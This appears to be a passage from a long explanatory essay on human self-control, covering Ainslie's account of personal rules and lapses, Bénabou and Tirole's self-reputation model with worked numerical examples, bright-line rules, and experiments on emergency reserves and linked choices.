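Ainslie thinks appetite can speed this up. If a recovering addict encounters a reminder of the drug and suspects that he might give in, his appetite rises in preparation. That makes giving in more likely, which arouses more appetite. Ainslie expects the effect to be strongest in people whose resolve is weak to moderate, because people who aren't trying to abstain keep their appetite fairly well satisfied, and people who are sure of abstaining don't expect to satisfy it. This loop is an inference from the theory and from familiar cases.

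### Why a lapse has to do damage

The drinker's rule held on ordinary Fridays because he believed a lapse would do so much damage. If he had thought one drink would leave his forecast at 0.05 instead of 0.3, he could have refused anything worth less than 68.8. A lapse deters him only if it would do real damage, so the belief that best protects him beforehand also leaves him with the lowest forecast if he does lapse.

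According to *The Dangers of Willpower* (Ainslie, 1999), someone who is just trying to cut down on smoking may have frequent bad weeks without much harm to their willpower. Someone who is determined to stop and watches every choice for signs of failure stakes so much on each one that a single lapse, if it ever happens, leads to "helpless surrender". Ainslie later made the same point about rules that people experience as part of their character, such as not being the kind of person who gets drunk. These self-predictions influence behavior the most, and a single lapse harms them the most.

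The value of the strict belief depends on how often the person will meet a temptation too strong for it. It is probably worth having for a drinker who meets one in twenty years. If he met one every few months, his rule would collapse so often that he might do better with a less demanding one.

Fear of a lapse won't restrain him if he expects to forgive himself afterwards. Once he has drunk, he would be better off putting his forecast back to 0.9 and carrying on. But if he knows on the evening itself that he will do this, he loses nothing by drinking and has no reason to refuse. Governments and parents have the same trouble with threats they would rather not carry out.

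In *Willpower and Personal Rules* (2004), Bénabou and Tirole note a problem with modeling personal rules as an ordinary repeated game between selves who already know how strong their will is. Such a game has infinitely many equilibria (patterns of choice from which no self would depart alone), and the selves could agree to start again after a lapse. In a model where the person learns about himself from the lapse, he finds out that his will is weaker than he hoped, and deciding to be lenient doesn't change that.

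### What a lapse reveals

Bénabou and Tirole assume that people are unsure how strong their will is, since a man who knew exactly would learn nothing from one drink. People find out how well they can resist a craving only during one, and later they can't accurately recall how it felt. But they more or less remember what they did, and from this they form a self-reputation, which is a belief about how strong their own will is.

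Some evidence supports these assumptions about memory. Daniel Kahneman and colleagues found that people's reports during painful medical procedures differed systematically from their later judgments of the whole experience. George Loewenstein and David Schkade described similar gaps for hunger, exhaustion and drug craving. People also have a motive to remember their feelings in a flattering way, and a remembered feeling is harder to check than a night's drinking, which leaves evidence such as an empty bottle.

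People may also act to get good news about themselves. In an experiment by George Quattrone and Amos Tversky, volunteers held a hand in very cold water. Those who believed that tolerating the cold was a sign of a healthy heart kept the hand in longer, and those who believed it was a sign of a bad heart took it out sooner, although neither choice could change the state of their heart. None of this evidence concerns personal rules directly, and in 2004 Bénabou and Tirole knew of no study testing whether self-reputation gives such rules their force.

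### A weekend in the model

The model covers two periods, which Bénabou and Tirole suggest thinking of as the two days of a weekend. The four players are the same person on the morning and afternoon of each day. Each morning he either starts drinking straight away or tries to stay sober. If he tries, he has a craving in the afternoon and either holds out or drinks. The payoffs below are illustrative.

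| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| a | Immediate pleasure of not trying | 1.5 |
| b | Later benefit of trying but giving up | 2 |
| B | Later benefit of holding out | 10 |
| c | Discomfort of holding out | 4 |
| γ | Morning markdown on later rewards | 0.5 |
| βL, βH | Afternoon markdown if the will is weak or strong | 0.48, 0.8 |
| δ | Discount from one day to the next | 0.95 |
| λ | Chance of remembering a lapse | 1 |

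The markdowns γ and β work like the β of beta-delta discounting. Marking down all later payoffs has the same effect as inflating immediate ones, so the morning's pleasure feels like a/γ and the afternoon's discomfort feels like c/β. The person knows γ, but he doesn't know whether his β, which is the same on both days, is βL or βH. He starts the weekend with confidence ρ, the probability he gives to having a strong will. On Saturday afternoon he learns his type from the craving, but by Sunday morning he has forgotten it and has to judge by what he remembers doing.

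At the last choice, on Sunday afternoon, he has no later days to consider. Holding out is worth B − b = 8 units more than giving up. The discomfort feels like 4/0.8 = 5 units to the strong-willed type, who holds out, and like 4/0.48 = 8.33 units to the weak-willed type, who gives up.

On Sunday morning he tries only if he is confident enough that he will hold out. Trying brings B − c, or 6, if he is strong-willed and 2 if he is weak-willed, while drinking at once feels like 1.5/0.5, or 3. The lowest confidence at which he will try, ρ*, satisfies:

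ρ*(B − c) + (1 − ρ*)b = a/γ

With these numbers, 6ρ* + 2(1 − ρ*) = 3, so ρ* is 0.25.

The strong-willed type also holds out on Saturday afternoon. The weak-willed type would lose 0.33 by holding out if Saturday were the only day, since the discomfort feels like 8.33 and the benefit is 8. But on Saturday he also cares whether he will try on Sunday, because he values trying at 2, even if he is bound to give up, and not trying at only 1.5. If holding out on Saturday made him sure to try on Sunday, he would gain an extra δλ(b − a), or 0.475, which is more than the 0.33 he loses.

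Proposition 1, the main result of the basic model, covers the case where this extra benefit is large enough to matter:

c/βL < B − b + δλ(b − a)

Here that means 8.33 < 8.475. There is then exactly one equilibrium. Someone whose starting confidence is very low doesn't try even on Saturday. Anyone above that minimum tries, and the strong-willed type always holds out. What the weak-willed type does depends on ρ. If ρ is at least ρ*, he holds out for certain. If it is lower, he holds out with a probability h that satisfies:

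ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)[h + (1 − λ)(1 − h)]) = ρ*

If he sometimes forgets lapses, there is also a lower band of confidence in which h is zero. The left-hand side is his confidence on Sunday morning when he remembers no lapse, calculated using Bayes' rule. If he does remember one, he doesn't try on Sunday.

Suppose that ρ is 0.2. With these numbers the minimum for trying on Saturday is 0.05, so he tries. If weak-willed people always gave up on Saturday, holding out would prove that a person was strong-willed. He would then be certain to try on Sunday, which would make holding out worthwhile for a weak-willed person too. If weak-willed people always held out, his confidence would stay at 0.2, which is too low for him to try on Sunday, and a weak-willed person would have suffered the craving for nothing. So weak-willed people hold out only some of the time, with probability h = 0.75. Holding out raises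 his confidence to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8h) = 0.25, exactly the threshold for trying on Sunday. He then tries with probability 0.70, which is just enough to make Saturday's effort worth 0.33 to a weak-willed person.

Out of 100 such people, 20 are strong-willed and hold out on Saturday. Of the 80 who are weak-willed, 60 hold out and 20 lapse. On Sunday, the 80 people who held out each put the chance that they are strong-willed at 20/80, or 0.25, and about 56 of them try again. The 20 who lapsed now know that they are weak-willed. None of them try, because trying would bring them 2 and drinking at once feels like 3.

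About 70% of the 60 weak-willed people who didn't lapse try again on Sunday, but none of the 20 who lapsed do. Both groups have the same strength of will, and lapsing doesn't make the craving any stronger. In this model, a lapse stops people from trying again only by changing what they believe about themselves.

Confidence matters even when tastes stay the same. If the weak-willed people had started with confidence of 0.3 instead of 0.2, all of them would have held out on Saturday, because their reputation would have been worth protecting. Only people who already had serious doubts lapse on Saturday.

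Forced abstinence can make people less likely to try to abstain later. Suppose a clinic locks up the same 100 people on Saturday so that they can't drink. They learn nothing about their willpower, so on Sunday their confidence is still 0.2 and none of them try. Left to themselves, 56 would have tried. Bénabou and Tirole use this to explain why people may relapse after enforced sobriety, and why children with very controlling parents may have trouble controlling themselves later. The result applies only to people with mid-range confidence. Those at 0.25 or above would try on Sunday either way, and those who would never have tried on Saturday lose nothing by being locked up.

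### Two explanations of precedent

Bénabou and Tirole took much of their theory from Ainslie, but they found him "much more elusive" on why misbehaving today should make misbehaving tomorrow more likely. They took his writing to suggest that people are uncertain about their own will and learn about it as they go. The passage they quote from his *Picoeconomics* supports this reading, since Ainslie wrote there that a tempted person is often truly ignorant of what he will choose in the future.

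Ainslie replied in 2012 that they had reached self-prediction by a "roundabout route". He thought they wanted to keep the exponential curve and the stable intentions that go with it, so they had to attribute temptation to a sudden extra weight on the present. Because a person who could foresee that weight would allow for it, their account also needed the assumption that people can't remember how strong it was and have to infer it from their actions. Ainslie thinks a hyperbolic curve makes this unnecessary, because people discover that they keep changing their minds and watch their present choices for signs of what they will do next.

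Both complaints have some merit. In the running example, the drop from 0.9 to 0.3 is assumed. The hyperbolic curve explains why the drinker would care about such a drop, but not why one drink should change his forecast. Bénabou and Tirole offer an explanation for that change. Their assumption about memory is also less contrived than Ainslie suggests, since many people remember that they drank without remembering how badly they wanted to.

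A choice can also be evidence about things that aren't fixed traits. The drinker may be unsure whether the rule still means anything to him, or whether he will find another loophole next Friday. In Ainslie's account, a rule can collapse even for someone whose will was never weak, if he loses confidence for a bad reason and then acts on that loss. In the basic model of Bénabou and Tirole, by contrast, only weak-willed people lapse, so anyone who concludes from a lapse that he is weak-willed is right.

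### When a rule survives

The basic model is too harsh because it assumes that a strong-willed person never gives up, so one remembered lapse proves weakness however good the person's record was. After one lapse, someone who had been sober for twenty years would conclude that they were weak, just as someone who had been sober for a week would. A good record can help only if the model allows strong-willed people to lapse now and then too.

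Bénabou and Tirole allow for this in a longer version of the model, in which the craving is sometimes so intense that even a strong-willed person gives up. Suppose this happens one evening in five and the other numbers stay the same. Trying becomes a little less attractive, so the confidence a person needs in order to try rises from 0.25 to about 0.31. If he clearly remembers that he lapsed on one of those evenings, his confidence doesn't change, because both types would have given up, and the rule survives.

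If he can't tell whether it was a bad evening or an ordinary one, his record decides the outcome. Suppose a weak-willed person would have given up on either. Someone who began with a confidence of 0.9 falls to 0.64 and goes on trying. Someone who began at 0.5 falls to 0.17 and stops. The starting confidence needed to survive such a doubtful lapse is about 0.69. (Bénabou and Tirole go on to show that plausible excuses can weaken self-control in some people and make others compulsive.)

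A rule can also survive because the person forgets the lapse. In the basic model, someone who gave up on Saturday but doesn't remember it on Sunday is in the same position as someone who held out. But weak-willed people hold out on Saturday only because they might remember giving up. With the numbers above, the condition in Proposition 1 fails if the chance of remembering a lapse is below about 0.70, and weak-willed people then always give in.

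### Containing the damage

A person who can't forget a lapse may still be able to limit what he concludes from it. If the drinker treats the evening with the rare bottle as a typical Friday, his forecast falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and the rule collapses. Suppose instead that he had lapsed at a wedding, and decides that he can't stay sober at weddings. If he goes to one every three months and drinks at all of them, he loses about 0.9 of the 22.1 units that the sober Fridays were worth, which leaves 21.2 for the other Fridays. If his forecasts for these are still 0.9 and 0.3, he would lose 12.7 units by drinking on an ordinary Friday, so he goes on refusing.

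Ainslie calls such an area of conceded failure a lapse district, after the vice districts that Victorian cities tolerated because they lacked the political will to suppress them. His examples are people who decide that they can't help panicking when they speak in public, losing their temper with incompetent clerks, or smoking after meals. They may not choose these exceptions deliberately. A district can form wherever a lapse threatens to spread, even in a very awkward place, because the person urgently needs some way to tell that situation apart from all the others.

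Inside the district, the person expects only more failure on each occasion and stops trying. After a while the situation seems to bring on the behavior without any moment of choice, and clinicians then call it a symptom. Ainslie's account would explain why people experience some of their voluntary acts as things that happen to them, and why the same person can have great self-control in most of life and none in one area.

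A convenient boundary can also encourage the first lapse. People who are usually careful with money may overspend on holiday because a holiday is clearly different from the rest of the year. Some alcoholics drink only when they have just finished a project, a school year or an election campaign. In these cases, people can see in advance that the damage will be limited, so they have less to lose by giving in. The long-term plan survives without eliminating the behavior it was meant to prevent.

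With some drugs, intoxication itself marks the boundary of a rule. Ainslie describes drinkers who abstain firmly until the first drink and then expect to lose control completely. They drink until they are exhausted. Once sober, they return to their rule, which is largely intact because they regard being drunk as a separate condition it never covered. Smoking satisfies people too quickly to produce such binges, so a smoker who alternates between control and loss of control needs another cue, such as the end of a meal.

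Bénabou and Tirole explain lapse districts through self-reputation. People probably use much the same willpower for eating, working and saving, so a lapse in one activity can lower their confidence in all of them. Having more to lose from each lapse helps self-control but also encourages compulsive strictness. Someone who admits he is hopeless about exercise gives up on exercise but protects his belief that he can finish his work. In slides for the same paper, Bénabou and Tirole suggest that people keep the two separate by reminding themselves that the activity they gave up on is unusually hard.

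### Reasons not to notice

A person can avoid this problem by not noticing the lapse. Ainslie points out that not noticing serves both the drinker's short-term and long-term interests, which seldom coincide. While he wants to drink, he would rather not notice that he is breaking the rule, because noticing might make him try to stop. Afterwards he would still rather not notice, because admitting the lapse would lower the confidence he needs to keep the rule next Friday.

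Ainslie compares a person who has lapsed to a country that threatened war if something happened and then saw it happen. The country doesn't want the war, but it also doesn't want its threats to lose credibility, so it may look for a way to seem not to have noticed. The person's task is harder because he has to hide the lapse from himself, and if he catches himself ignoring it, he has noticed it. Ainslie thinks people learn to overlook lapses by trial and error, and keep doing it because it makes them feel better, without knowing why. So money disappears from strict budgets, and people who say they eat very little gain weight.

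Ainslie distinguishes two ways of doing this. In repression a person doesn't see the act at all, and in denial he sees it but doesn't count it as a lapse. He cites an experiment by Danica Mijovic-Prelec and Drazen Prelec in which people deceived themselves about their performance for trivial motives when the standard for judging it was vague enough. This makes it plausible that people would do the same when an entire diet is at stake.

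Ainslie also tries to connect this blindness with dissociation, a psychiatric term for serious breaks in memory or identity. In surveys he cites, 39% of 100 patients treated for substance abuse and 41% of 265 male veterans in a substance abuse programme had a dissociative disorder. He admits that such figures suggest a relationship without showing what it is. Trauma could account for much of the relationship, since it can lead to both drug use and dissociation. In another study he cites, 59% of women in a drug rehabilitation programme had post-traumatic stress disorder.

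Keeping a written record makes lapses harder to overlook. Bénabou and Tirole quote Ainslie's observation that patients who write down their impulsive acts, or the times they avoided one, commit fewer. In their slides, they add the example of Charles Darwin, who immediately wrote down any fact that went against his results because he had found that he forgot such facts more easily than favorable ones.

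A person who has lapsed would rather not record it, because an entry that says "I drank" can only discourage him tomorrow. Bénabou and Tirole work out a version of their model in which keeping a record can still help. Each evening the person can write that he held out, write that he lapsed, or leave the page blank. A true entry takes a little effort, and a believable false one must take enough effort that lying isn't worth it, especially since other evidence may expose the lie. People who held out then write it down, because they want to be reminded of it, and people who lapsed write nothing. A person who finds a blank page the next morning therefore concludes that he lapsed.

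## Exceptions, bright lines and the price of rigid rules

A diary entry showing that the drinker had whiskey on 31 December doesn't establish that he broke his rule, because he may have decided that the rule did not cover New Year's Eve. People who have kept a rule for some time usually argue with themselves about whether it applies tonight, and seldom about whether sobriety is worth having. Ainslie thinks temptation depends less on how near the bottle is than on whether the drinker can find a believable reason to make an exception.

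### Why an exception always pays tonight

Suppose New Year's Eve falls on a Friday, and that evening the drinker compares two rules, "never drink" and "never drink except on New Year's Eve". The looser rule is worth about 10 units more to him, as "just this once" was. It also means he will drink next New Year's Eve, but a year in advance that loss counts as only about 0.1. On any other Friday, a rule with an exception for that Friday would have the same advantage of about 10.

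At the start of December he would have ranked the two rules in the opposite order, because the drink was then worth 1.9 to him and the sober evening 3.1. Ainslie describes how exceptions multiply. An alcoholic reasons that a drink on New Year's Eve has no bearing on the rest of the year, and then the same seems true of her birthday, a friend's birthday, and Saturdays.

The drinker may hold back because he is unsure how he will see the drink later. If he looks back next week and calls it a lapse, his forecast falls from 0.9 to 0.3 and he loses 13.3 units. If he still thinks it was a fair exception, he loses almost nothing. Since he gains 10 units by drinking, he will drink unless he thinks the chance of calling it a lapse is above about three in four. He will therefore drink even if he has only a one-in-three chance of still believing his excuse next week.

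### Telling an exception from an excuse

Rationalization means finding a reason for an exception because one already wants what the exception would permit. The reason may be true. It may really be New Year's Eve, or the host may really have spent all afternoon on the cake. It is still a rationalization if the person would not have accepted the same reason before the temptation came close. A legitimate exception is one they would have granted in advance, had they thought of the case.

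In the running example, the drinker is tempted on the evening itself by any drink worth more than 50. A month ahead, he would have allowed only a drink worth more than about 97. On the night, he therefore wants any drink between those two values, even though he would have ruled it out earlier. The ordinary whiskey at 60 and the rare bottle at 65 are both well inside that range.

Bénabou and Tirole list cases in which even a very strong-willed person should make an exception, such as real illness, an important family occasion, extreme weather for someone who runs every day, and a special dessert that it would be rude to refuse. Some of these exceptions are easier to abuse than others. A runner would have agreed in advance to skip a run if he had a high fever, and he can remember the thermometer reading afterwards. A runner who feels a bit run down may also be ill, but his only evidence is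 how he feels.

A wedding has a fixed date, and there are only a few in a year. Refusing the toast might offend the couple, which is a reason to drink the toast but not three whiskeys after it. New Year's Eve is just as easy to verify, but the date adds little to the value of the drink, so it fails the test for this drinker. The host's dessert is probably the hardest case, because friends cook often and the person judging how hurt the host would be also wants the dessert.

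### What makes a line bright

A bright line is a boundary that stands out from all nearby alternatives. Ainslie took the term from lawyers and negotiators, who found that such boundaries keep a settlement stable when one side's bargaining power changes a little. In a drinker's personal rule, the two sides are the same person in the morning and at the bar.

"No drinks" is a bright line because one drink differs in kind from none. A limit of two drinks is not a bright line, because a drinker can argue for a third on much the same grounds as the second. He can also pour two very large ones, or decide that wine with dinner never counted. Ainslie makes the same contrast between heroin and food. A person giving up heroin can refuse all of it, but a dieter has to decide at every meal how much is allowed, and can gradually make the diet useless without ever clearly breaking it.

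Thomas Schelling had described the underlying idea, the focal point, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Many chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. A focal point is an option like these, which each person picks because they expect the other to pick it. Schelling applied this to limited war. Two enemies can settle on using no poison gas without discussing it, but to settle on "some gas" they would have to work out how much, where and in what circumstances.

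The drinker also has to coordinate with the person he will be next Friday, whom he can't consult. If his rule is total abstinence, he can be nearly certain that he will later see any drink as a lapse, so he expects to lose the full 13.3 units. If his limit is two drinks, he might give himself an even chance of excusing a third. That reduces the expected loss to about 6.7 units, so a third drink is worth taking if he values it at 10 units more than stopping.

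Members of Alcoholics Anonymous admit that they are helpless against alcohol. Ainslie thinks they are rejecting only the ordinary use of willpower, in which people risk a little of their credibility on an exception and trust that enough will be left. Someone who believes that any exception will end in loss of control risks their whole sobriety with every drink.

### Do bright lines make abstaining easier?

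Many Orthodox Jews who smoke heavily on the other six days abstain on the Sabbath, which lasts about 25 hours from Friday evening. Dar, Stronguin and Marouani (2005), in *Craving to smoke in orthodox Jewish smokers who abstain on the Sabbath*, questioned 20 such smokers about a Sabbath, a working day on which they smoked as usual, and a working day on which the researchers had them abstain. The smokers reported less craving on the Sabbath than on either working day, including the one when they could smoke. They also found the Sabbath easier to get through than the working day without cigarettes.

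Weaker addiction does not seem to explain this. *Nicotine Addiction and Withdrawal among Orthodox Jews* (2017) compared Orthodox and non-Orthodox men and found both groups strongly addicted, with similar cravings after a weekday night without smoking. Yet the Orthodox men reported little craving and few withdrawal symptoms on the Sabbath. ISRAEL21c's *Smoking* describes a study in which Dar's team found that flight attendants' craving rose as landing approached, whether the flight was short or long.

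Craving in these studies followed the prospect of a cigarette more closely than the time since the last one. That fits Ainslie's view that appetite grows when people suspect they might give in, and that abstaining is easier for people who are sure they will do it. But an airline enforces its smoking ban, and an Orthodox smoker spends the Sabbath among people who would notice a cigarette, with few of the usual reminders to smoke. The studies therefore support the value of certainty, but they can't show how much of it a person could get from a bright line alone.

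Trials that compare abrupt with gradual quitting don't test Ainslie's claim, because both groups are heading for the same bright line, no cigarettes at all. A test would need a group that aimed to go on smoking a little. In 2016, Nicola Lindson-Hawley and colleagues reported on 697 British smokers, half of whom stopped abruptly on a set day while the other half first cut down over two weeks. After four weeks, 49% of the abrupt group and 39% of the gradual group were abstinent, and after six months 22% and 15.5% were. A 2019 Cochrane review of many such trials found no overall difference between the two methods.

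Ainslie wrote in 2012 that most smokers eventually quit for good and about half of alcoholics do, but that only 5% of overweight dieters keep the weight off. Unlike dieters, smokers and drinkers can aim for zero. His figures came from work published between 1975 and 2002, and later ones make the contrast less clear. According to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, more than half of American smokers tried to quit in 2022 and fewer than one in ten succeeded, so the high lifetime rate reflects repeated attempts. Sharif and Shu (2021), in *Nudging persistence after failure through emergency reserves*, cite an estimate that up to 66% of people who succeed in losing weight regain most of it, which means at least about a third don't. Deborah Dawson and colleagues surveyed Americans with a history of alcohol dependence and found in 2005 that about as many were drinking at low-risk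 levels as were abstaining.

The comparison also has confounds that better figures would not remove. Loewenstein and O'Donoghue point out that dieters have to eat something, so they restrict how much they eat, and that guilt about overeating tends to spread to ordinary meals. So eating, the activity with no bright line, is also the one that nobody can give up. Weight loss also makes people hungrier, and drugs such as semaglutide help people lose weight by reducing appetite, without giving them a clearer rule. A fairer test would stay within one activity and compare, say, people who eat no sweets with people who try to eat fewer.

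### Four rules and who gives in

Even if bright lines are easier to keep, a rule with sensible exceptions would be better if people could rely on it. Bénabou and Tirole work out when people can rely on such a rule, using the longer version of their weekend model, in which some evenings are much harder than others. A strong-willed person always holds out on an ordinary evening, and a weak-willed person always gives in on a hard one. The rule determines only what strong-willed people do on hard evenings and what weak-willed people do on ordinary ones.

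| Rule | Strong will, ordinary evening | Strong will, hard evening | Weak will, ordinary evening | Weak will, hard evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impulsive | Holds out | Gives in | Gives in | Gives in |
| Flexible | Holds out | Gives in | Holds out | Gives in |
| Bright-line | Holds out | Holds out | Holds out | Gives in |
| Compulsive | Holds out | Holds out | Gives in | Gives in |

The flexible rule is often the best, since people resist when resisting is worthwhile and avoid the discomfort when it isn't. Suppose again that one evening in five is hard, and that holding out then causes 9 units of discomfort instead of 4. Holding out still brings 8 units more later benefit than giving in, so on a hard evening even a calm adviser would tell the drinker to have the drink. As before, he needs a confidence of about 0.31 to try again the next day.

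Proposition 2 covers people who can always tell afterwards whether an evening was hard or ordinary. With these numbers, those who start with a confidence of 0.31 or more can keep the flexible rule. A drink on a hard evening leaves their confidence unchanged, and on ordinary evenings even the weak-willed hold out to protect their self-reputation. A strong-willed person who starts with less confidence has to hold out on hard evenings too, because only that would convince him that he is strong-willed.

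### When nobody can check the excuse

Under Proposition 3, the flexible rule fails when people can't tell afterwards whether an evening was hard, or can always come up with a story that it was. If a person started with a confidence of 0.5 and everyone followed the flexible rule, a remembered drink would mean only that the evening had been hard, so his confidence would stay at 0.5 and he would try again. But a weak-willed person could then drink on an ordinary evening, call it a hard one, and lose nothing. He would do so, and a remembered drink would therefore become evidence of a weak will.

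Two other patterns can take its place. In one, weak-willed people sometimes abuse the excuse. At a starting confidence of 0.5, they give in on 30% of ordinary evenings, which is just often enough to lower the confidence of someone who remembers a lapse to 0.31. At 0.6 they give in on about 58% of ordinary evenings, and above 0.69 on all of them. A person with a better record more readily believes his own excuses, so he can invent them more often.

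The other pattern is the bright-line rule, under which he takes any drink as proof of weakness, however hard the evening was. Weak-willed people then abstain on every ordinary evening. The drawback is that strong-willed people also abstain on hard evenings, when they put up with 9 units of discomfort for 8 units of benefit. Either pattern can sustain itself, and Bénabou and Tirole do not claim to know which one a given person will settle into.

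They also consider a rule about thinking, "never look for excuses", which can enforce itself. If people with good excuses don't need to search for them, then someone who remembers spending the evening looking for an excuse has reason to suspect that he had no good one. A person can also make honest exceptions easier to check by tying them to something he can verify later, such as a date or a doctor's note. That moves him closer to the conditions of Proposition 2.

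Strictness can also do harm without any benefit. Suppose now that weak-willed people cannot hold out even on ordinary evenings (with a β of 0.4 instead of 0.48), and that excuses can be checked. A strong-willed person with a confidence of 0.5 faces a hard evening. If he regards a drink on such an evening as forgivable, he drinks, his confidence stays at 0.5, and he tries again the next day. If he regards any drink as proof of weakness, drinking would make him stop trying. That would lose him 3.5 units, while holding out feels like a loss of only 3.25, so he holds out. Strong-willed people who think this way never drink, so a drink really is proof of weakness. But he has suffered 9 units of discomfort for 8 of benefit, and he would have kept trying anyway if he had regarded the drink as forgivable.

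This compulsive rule becomes harder to avoid when excuses can't be checked, because the confidence a person needs for the kinder view to work then rises from 0.31 to 0.69. Bénabou and Tirole use the model to predict that easy excuses should make weak-willed people laxer and strong-willed people more compulsive. They regard this prediction as new and testable.

### Misers, anorexia and lines in the wrong place

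Bénabou and Tirole apply the compulsive rule to misers, workaholics and people with anorexia. In the model, such people are afraid of finding out that they care too little about the future, though they may seem to care too much. They treat every choice as a test, even when the stakes are small. Bénabou and Tirole add that someone with anorexia might be better off if she could forget her lapses altogether, because she would then try less hard to control her weight. These are applications of a model, with no data from patients, and anorexia surely has other causes.

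Some experimental evidence suggests that people find their own rules too strict. Ran Kivetz and Itamar Simonson asked people which prize they would want if they won a lottery. About a quarter preferred a luxury such as a massage or a gourmet meal to cash of equal or greater value, although they could have bought the luxury with the cash. They explained that they would have spent the cash on something like the rent. When the alternative to cash was credit for groceries, 92% chose the cash.

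Rigid rules can also lead to what Ainslie calls legalism. When a choice matters mainly as a precedent, people think more about how it will look later and less about what they would get from it. Someone may refuse a harmless drink because he fears he will later see it as a lapse. Ainslie adds that people tend to base their rules on whatever they can count, and the easiest thing to count may not be what matters most to them. "Eat what you need" might serve a person with anorexia far better than a calorie limit, but she can't easily tell whether she has kept to it. A rule about saving can turn someone into a miser, because he can count money in a way that he can't count generosity or pleasure.

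A bright line can end up in the wrong place, as Jon Elster's example shows. Elster wanted to eat cream cake, wished he didn't because he was vain about his figure, and also wished he were less vain. He could have made a workable rule against eating cake, but hardly one against acts of vanity. His wish to stay slim would therefore have prevailed over both his desire for cake and his deeper wish to be less vain.

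Richard Herrnstein and colleagues found a similar preference for what is countable in a laboratory game. Players could take a larger sum now, but doing so made their later choices worse. If it shrank the later sums, most players soon learned to take the smaller sum first. If it lengthened the later delays, players kept taking the larger sum and earned less overall, until Herrnstein pointed out the delays. Ainslie concedes that the game tests what people notice, not how well they control themselves.

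Colin Camerer and colleagues found that many New York taxi drivers stopped for the day once they had earned a fixed amount, which may be an example of a rigid personal rule. A daily target gives a tired driver a clear line that helps him resist going home early. But it also means working longest on slow days, when an hour brings in least, and stopping early on busy ones. Henry Farber has disputed the finding, so it is safer to use it as an illustration than as proof.

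### Slack decided in advance

Once someone has broken a strict rule, they may also have no unbroken record left to protect. Sharif and Shu describe an industrial laundry that introduced an award for good attendance. Workers who had been punctual before became less so once they had missed a single day. This was an employer's scheme, not a personal rule, but a rule of no sweets this month has the same weakness if it is broken on the fourth.

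Sharif and Shu tested a remedy called an emergency reserve, a small amount of slack set in advance that people can use with some downside. In their main study, 273 students and staff at an American university recorded their steps every day for four weeks. Each had a daily target 20% above their usual average. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of four weekly goals, with no payment for success.

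| Weekly goal | Days on target per week | On target the day after a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Seven days | 2.83 | 37% |
| Five days | 3.11 | 44% |
| Seven days, with two skips a week | 4.00 | 55% |
| Seven days, with eight skips over the four weeks | 3.82 | 48% |

The second and third goals required exactly the same thing, five days out of seven, but people with the two skips met their target on almost one more day a week. The advantage was still there after the first miss of the week, when people with either goal could still succeed. About 60% of those with weekly skips were back on target the next day, compared with 42% of those with the five-day goal. (With the monthly skips, the advantage over the five-day goal across all misses was small enough to be chance.)

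People who applied a skip after a miss recovered more often, and those who didn't apply one did no better than people without a reserve. Using the skip may have helped, or keener walkers may have been more likely to click the button. The spreadsheet marked a skip with the same blue bar as a day on target, so a covered miss did not look like a miss.

In an online experiment with 1,206 people, Sharif and Shu controlled who failed. Participants had five word puzzles to solve, and half of them got a second puzzle that most could not finish in time. Those whose goal was to solve all five tried an average of 1.50 more puzzles after failing and 2.03 after succeeding. Those with the same goal and one emergency point tried 2.02 and 2.04, so failing made almost no difference to them. Those whose goal was four puzzles tried 1.79 after failing, but the experiment did not clearly show that failing discouraged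 them more than it did people with an emergency point. The advantage of an emergency point is therefore better established over a strict goal than over an easy one.

Sharif (2017), in *The Benefits of Emergency Reserves in Goal Preference and Persistence*, gave 226 people a tedious typing task to do every day for a week, paying a dollar for each day completed and a five-dollar bonus for meeting a goal. Among people whose goal was seven days but who could miss two if they needed to, 52.5% earned the bonus. Among those whose goal was five days, 25.9% earned it, although both groups needed to complete only five days. The figure was 33.9% for people told that their goal was five days but that they should aim for seven. Among those with a strict goal of seven days, 21.1% earned the bonus and 31.6% completed at least five days.

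Sharif's explanation is that people try not to use the reserve, so using it must have some drawback, even if only that they feel reluctant. In a later experiment reported by the UCLA Anderson Review, people with a reserve worked longer on a difficult puzzle than people who could not reach their goal without solving it.

Ainslie's theory fits one half of these results better than the other. If the drinker is allowed two skips a year, he gains 10 by using one on the first Friday, and he has no wish to save it because he now prefers to be sober on later Fridays. The theory therefore predicts that he will use both skips in the first two weeks. The people in Sharif's experiments seem to have been more careful with theirs, perhaps because they treated the word "emergency" as a second rule about when a skip was allowed.

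The theory fits well with what happens after the drinker has used up his skips. As long as he sees the two drinks as skips, his forecasts for the other Fridays are still 0.9 and 0.3, so he would again lose 13.3 units by drinking on the third Friday. He has lost two evenings but still has the rule, which he lost when he drank from the rare bottle without any such provision and his forecast fell to 0.5.

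Using an exception defined in advance sets no precedent if it gives the person no new reason to expect to break the rule on other days. For this to hold, the person must have chosen the exception while the temptation was still far off, and must be able to tell afterwards that it covered the case. The exception must also expire, or come up too rarely to undermine the rule. The Orthodox smokers' week meets these conditions. Smoking on Sunday gives them no reason to expect to smoke next Saturday, because sundown separates the two days and nobody can move it. Jewish law also suspends the Sabbath prohibitions to save a life, so someone who drives a dying neighbour to hospital has not broken the Sabbath.

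None of the experiments involved a craving. A smoker who has one cigarette may want a second, but missing a day's walking does not make a person want to walk less the next morning, so a skip could be much riskier for someone giving up nicotine or alcohol. Sharif told Knowledge at Wharton that the best size for a reserve and the point at which it stops helping were questions for further research. Whatever the reserve's size, a person has to avoid adding to it when tempted. A drinker who has used his two skips and allows himself a third at the bar sets a precedent for allowing a fourth.

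## Experiments on linked choices

Experimenters have tested both of Ainslie's predictions about linked choices. The bundling prediction is that people choose more patiently when one decision settles a whole series. The precedent prediction is that they also choose more patiently when they remain free to choose each time but take today's choice as a sign of later ones. Personal rules depend on the precedent prediction, but most of the experimental evidence is about bundling.

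Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello tested both predictions in *Making Choices in Anticipation of Similar Future Choices Can Increase Self-Control* (2001). They had 60 people choose between a smaller sum of money sooner and a larger sum later, and then presented the choice as one of five on different dates. They told one group only that the choice would come up again. They told another group that the choice they made now was also "the best indication of how you will choose every time." A third group had to choose once for all five dates. Some of the people who had at first preferred the sooner money now switched:

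| Group | Switched to the larger, later sum |
|---|---|
| Told that the choice would recur | 33% |
| Told that it also predicted their later choices | 46% |
| Chose once for all five dates | 84% |

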